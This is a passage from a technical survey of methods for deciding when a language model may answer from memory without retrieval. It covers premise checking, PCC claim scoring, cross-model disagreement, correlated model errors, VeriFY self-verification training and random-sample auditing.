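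Adding these features to uncertainty scores did no better than using the best features alone. Marina and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of signal mostly substitute for each other. This makes the combination less promising for catching confident errors, because a second signal helps only if it is low when confidence is wrongly high.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) replaces page views with the number of times a subject appears in the training text. This count better reflects what the model had a chance to learn, but developers of the leading models rarely publish their training text.

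A popularity rule also misses confident errors about well-known subjects. It would skip retrieval for all four earlier examples, because the Great Wall of China, Saturn, Albert Einstein and Greenland are all popular. A rule for facts that change could catch the outdated count of Saturn's moons. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise questions whose answers change. A review of the classifier's mistakes found that it flagged stable facts as changeable about twice as often as the reverse. This leads to unnecessary lookups, but it is safer than skipping necessary ones. The classifier had trouble with superlatives such as "biggest", and with questions about people, because an answer about a living person can still change and the classifier may lack information on whether the person has died.

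### Checking the premise first

For the question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize, checking the premise would work better than checking the answer. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* proposes doing this before the model answers. The system turns the question into a logical statement, which here would include the claim that Einstein won two Nobel Prizes. It then looks up each premise and adds the results to the model's prompt. The paper reports fewer hallucinations and more accurate answers. The method doesn't need token probabilities.

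But this check uses retrieval, and almost every question presupposes something, even if only that the person or place in it exists. Looking up every premise would remove the savings from skipping retrieval. A designer could limit the lookups to questions that assume a specific event, such as a win, a death or a resignation. The model could also list and check the premises from memory, which requires only a short extra call. This might work for the Einstein question, since a model may have learned that he won one prize and still give a year for the second when asked. It would fail where the model has learned the same mistake that the user is making.

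The four-phase pipeline wrongly confirmed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. The paper describing it also suggests checking whether a question is answerable before searching. Checking for false premises doesn't help with the questions about the Great Wall, Saturn or Greenland, because they don't contain any.

### Looking up only the doubtful claims

An answer of several sentences may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones. A system can split the answer into claims, score each one and look up only those that fail. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring method called PCC, which combines two signals.

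The first is certainty. As with P(True), the system asks the model whether the claim is true or false, but it takes the gap between the total probabilities of the tokens for each verdict:

certainty = |p(true) − p(false)|

The formula doesn't apply when the two most likely tokens give the same verdict, such as "True" and "true". Certainty is then set to 1, which can badly overstate it. For example, if those two tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and "False" and "false" have 0.24 and 0.21, the formula would give a certainty of only 0.10.

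The second signal is consistency. The model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, and several on the assumption that it is false. A separate model then estimates how strongly each explanation in one group contradicts each one in the other:

consistency = 1 − average contradiction

Suppose a model explains the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. If the model has learned that the capital is Canberra, it will mention Canberra both times, so its explanations agree and consistency is high. If it just generates support for each assumption, the explanations will contradict each other.

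The two signals lead to four routes:

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gives its verdict with no search |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly until the evidence seems sufficient |

The second row is the useful one for confident errors, because a self-check based only on certainty would let those claims through. In that group, the narrow search also had higher F1 scores than the repeated one, at 0.66 against 0.58 on scientific claims and 0.67 against 0.55 on claims written by language models.

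With GPT-4o, the full system beat four other fact-checkers on both true and false claims in all three test sets. Its largest gains over FIRE, which searches when the model's stated confidence is low, were on claims that require combining four facts. On those, its F1 was 0.52 against FIRE's 0.39 for true claims, and 0.76 against 0.66 for false ones. With other models, most of its results were also better than FIRE's. Two of the three test sets had fewer than 200 claims.

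Wang and colleagues present PCC as a way to avoid needless searches, but they don't report how many searches it avoided or how many of the unsearched verdicts were wrong. The scoring also takes a lot of compute. Even with three explanations on each side, the model writes six per claim, or 30 for an answer with five claims. The combined score may not be necessary, since consistency alone was better calibrated in 9 of 15 pairings of model and dataset.

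Scoring by claim also reduces the number of answers that skip retrieval completely, because one doubtful claim triggers a search. A myth that the model has firmly learned as fact will appear in both sets of explanations, so it scores high on certainty and consistency and skips the search.

### Asking a different model

A second model learned from different data, or at least went through different training, so it may not share the first model's mistake. The cheapest version has the second model read the answer without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprised the second model is by the answer's tokens:

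surprise = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

In one example, Llama 3 8B incorrectly outputs 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.02, the surprise would be 1/0.02 = 50, and the system could send the question to retrieval.

On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. But on closed-book TriviaQA, which is much closer to the task a gate faces, the first model's own entropy did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). On a version of TriviaQA with documents, Qwen's surprise at Mistral's answers had an AUROC of only 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Those two models were almost equally accurate, and across the TriviaQA pairs, the check worked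 better when the second model was clearly stronger than the first.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare written answers from several models. They take the average similarity among one model's own answers and subtract its average similarity to other models' answers. If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to those of four other models, the gap is 0.55, which suggests that the model is repeating an error. Direct evidence on confident errors comes from the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, where the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The method used ten samples, two from each of five small models. This is no more than an ordinary agreement check with ten samples uses, but it is still a lot for deciding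 whether to retrieve.

### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model can't catch an error it shares with the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake.

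Other tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and a given Claude model were both wrong on 12 to 15 questions and chose the same wrong option in 50–71% of those cases, compared with 27–38% expected by chance. Both models tended to be confident in these shared errors. These samples are tiny, and some questions may have faulty answer keys.

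All these figures come from multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few wrong answers per question. Two models writing their own answers should make the same mistake less often, unless they are repeating a common myth.

A system can retrieve whenever two models disagree, without determining which one is right. Suppose a second model also answers the 4,000 questions that skipped retrieval. Of the 200 that the first model got confidently wrong, it answers half correctly, and on the other 100 it repeats the first model's mistake 60% of the time. The system then sends 140 errors to retrieval and misses 60. If the second model also gets 5% of the other 3,800 questions wrong, it triggers 190 needless lookups. The total is 330 lookups, or about 8% of the 4,000 questions, plus 4,000 extra answers from the second model. If the second model repeated the mistake 87% of the time, matching the overlap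 in the Colombian test, the system would miss 87 errors instead of 60.

The choice of checker seems to matter as much as its independence. Among the 14 models tested in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), those that hallucinated less were also better at finding false passages, probably because both tasks depend on remembered facts. On questions about medical images in *PROVE* (2026), checking by another model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for self-checking. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.80 checking its own answers, while the other models reached only about 0.65 on theirs. Some of the benefit of a second model may therefore come from using a better model. A designer who can run the better model on every answer that skips retrieval should consider having it answer the questions instead.

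### Training a model to verify its own facts

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFY, which trains a model to check its answer before giving it. The model writes a first answer, then a related question that tests it, such as a rephrasing of the original question or a question about something the answer implies. It answers that question, answers the original again, and abstains if it judges that its two answers to the original disagree.

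The training examples contain the model's own false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. The team therefore leaves those parts out of the training objective:

loss = −Σ log p(token), summed only over the parts without false answers

The model still sees the false answers as context, so it can learn how to respond to them. A stricter version leaves out everything up to and including the last false answer. The table gives results for the stricter version on TriviaQA, as shares of all questions. The last column is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model declined to answer.

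| Model | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5% | 40.8% | 55.5% | 19.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5% | 40.5% | 52.2% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 21.4% | 62.4% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 42.8% | 51.7% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 32.2% | 61.1% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 14.8% | 75.8% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
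| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% | 22.0% | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% | 23.1% | 70.9% | 7.2% | 7.7% |

Wrong answers fell by 34–76%, although the paper's abstract gives a different range, 9.7–53.3%. If a gate retrieved only when the model abstained, Gemma 2 9B would skip retrieval on about 85% of the questions and get 12% of those wrong.

VeriFY's gain over comparing repeated samples varies a lot between models. For Gemma 2 9B, sampling left 11.3% of answers wrong and withheld 4.4% of the right ones, almost the same as VeriFY. For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling left only 2.1% wrong but withheld 21.5% of the right ones.

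VeriFY let through many more errors on datasets that weren't used in its training. Of the answers that Gemma 2 9B still gave, 46% were wrong on HotpotQA and 38% on Natural Questions. Training also worked poorly when the examples were generated by a different model family, and the trained models kept answering almost every question.

Altinisik and colleagues selected their training examples in a way that may explain why some errors survive. They kept cases where the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, and cases where the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded cases where the model repeated a wrong answer, because these would have taught it to trust false answers. The training data therefore contains no examples of repeated errors, which a consistency check is least able to catch.

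VeriFY needs only one call, but it adds text to every answer. Dong and colleagues measured 27 ms per token for Qwen3-8B, so a 60-token verification would add about 1.6 seconds. Retrieving a passage and answering from it took 0.13 seconds on the same hardware. For short questions, VeriFY therefore makes more sense where no good document collection exists.

### Auditing a random sample

A system can also look up some of the exited answers after returning them. This doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on another model's memory, so it can reveal errors that every earlier check missed. Checking 2% of 4,000 daily exits means checking 80 answers. If the error rate is e, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

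1 − (1 − e)⁸⁰

The chance of finding at least one error in a day's sample is 55% if the error rate is 1% and 98% if it is 5%. A day with no errors in the sample is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 5%, but does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% takes longer. The expected number of errors in one day's sample rises from 4 to 6.4, and chance alone can easily produce that difference. The alarm in the next table is set to go off no more than about 5% of the time when the true rate is still 5%.

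| Days of checks | Answers checked | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 or more | 31% |
| 5 | 400 | 28 or more | 79% |
| 8 | 640 | 42 or more | 92% |

It takes about five days to distinguish the two rates with 80% reliability, and eight days with more than 90%. At an error rate of 8%, users would see about 1,600 wrong answers in those five days. An audit can correct only the answers it samples, so it is mainly useful for helping the designer decide when to raise the threshold or stop skipping retrieval.

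The lookups add only 2% of the number the gate avoided, but judging the answers takes more work. At three minutes each, 80 answers would take a person four hours a day. A model could compare each answer with the retrieved documents instead, but its mistakes would distort the measured error rate. If it caught 90% of wrong answers and also rejected 3% of right ones, a true error rate of 5% would be measured as 7.4%, or about 29 errors in 400 answers, which is enough to set off the five-day alarm. A person should at least review the answers the model rejects.

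A low overall error rate can also hide a high one in a single field. If 80 of the 4,000 daily exits concern drug doses, a 2% sample includes fewer than two of them a day. Collecting the 59 error-free answers needed to certify an error rate of at most 5% in that field would take about 37 days. It is better to sample high-stakes subjects more heavily and correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

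### Telling the user

Finally, the system can label answers given without retrieval as coming from memory, with no source checked. This takes almost no compute and covers every confident error, including those that all the other methods miss. But the experiments on gates measured only the answers, so they don't show whether the label changes how much people rely on them.

A label alone probably wouldn't help much. With a 5% error rate, it would appear on 19 right answers for every wrong one, and users might learn to ignore it. Those who took it seriously would have to look up every answer themselves. A button that runs the search would be more useful, because the system would then retrieve only when the user thinks the answer matters enough to check.
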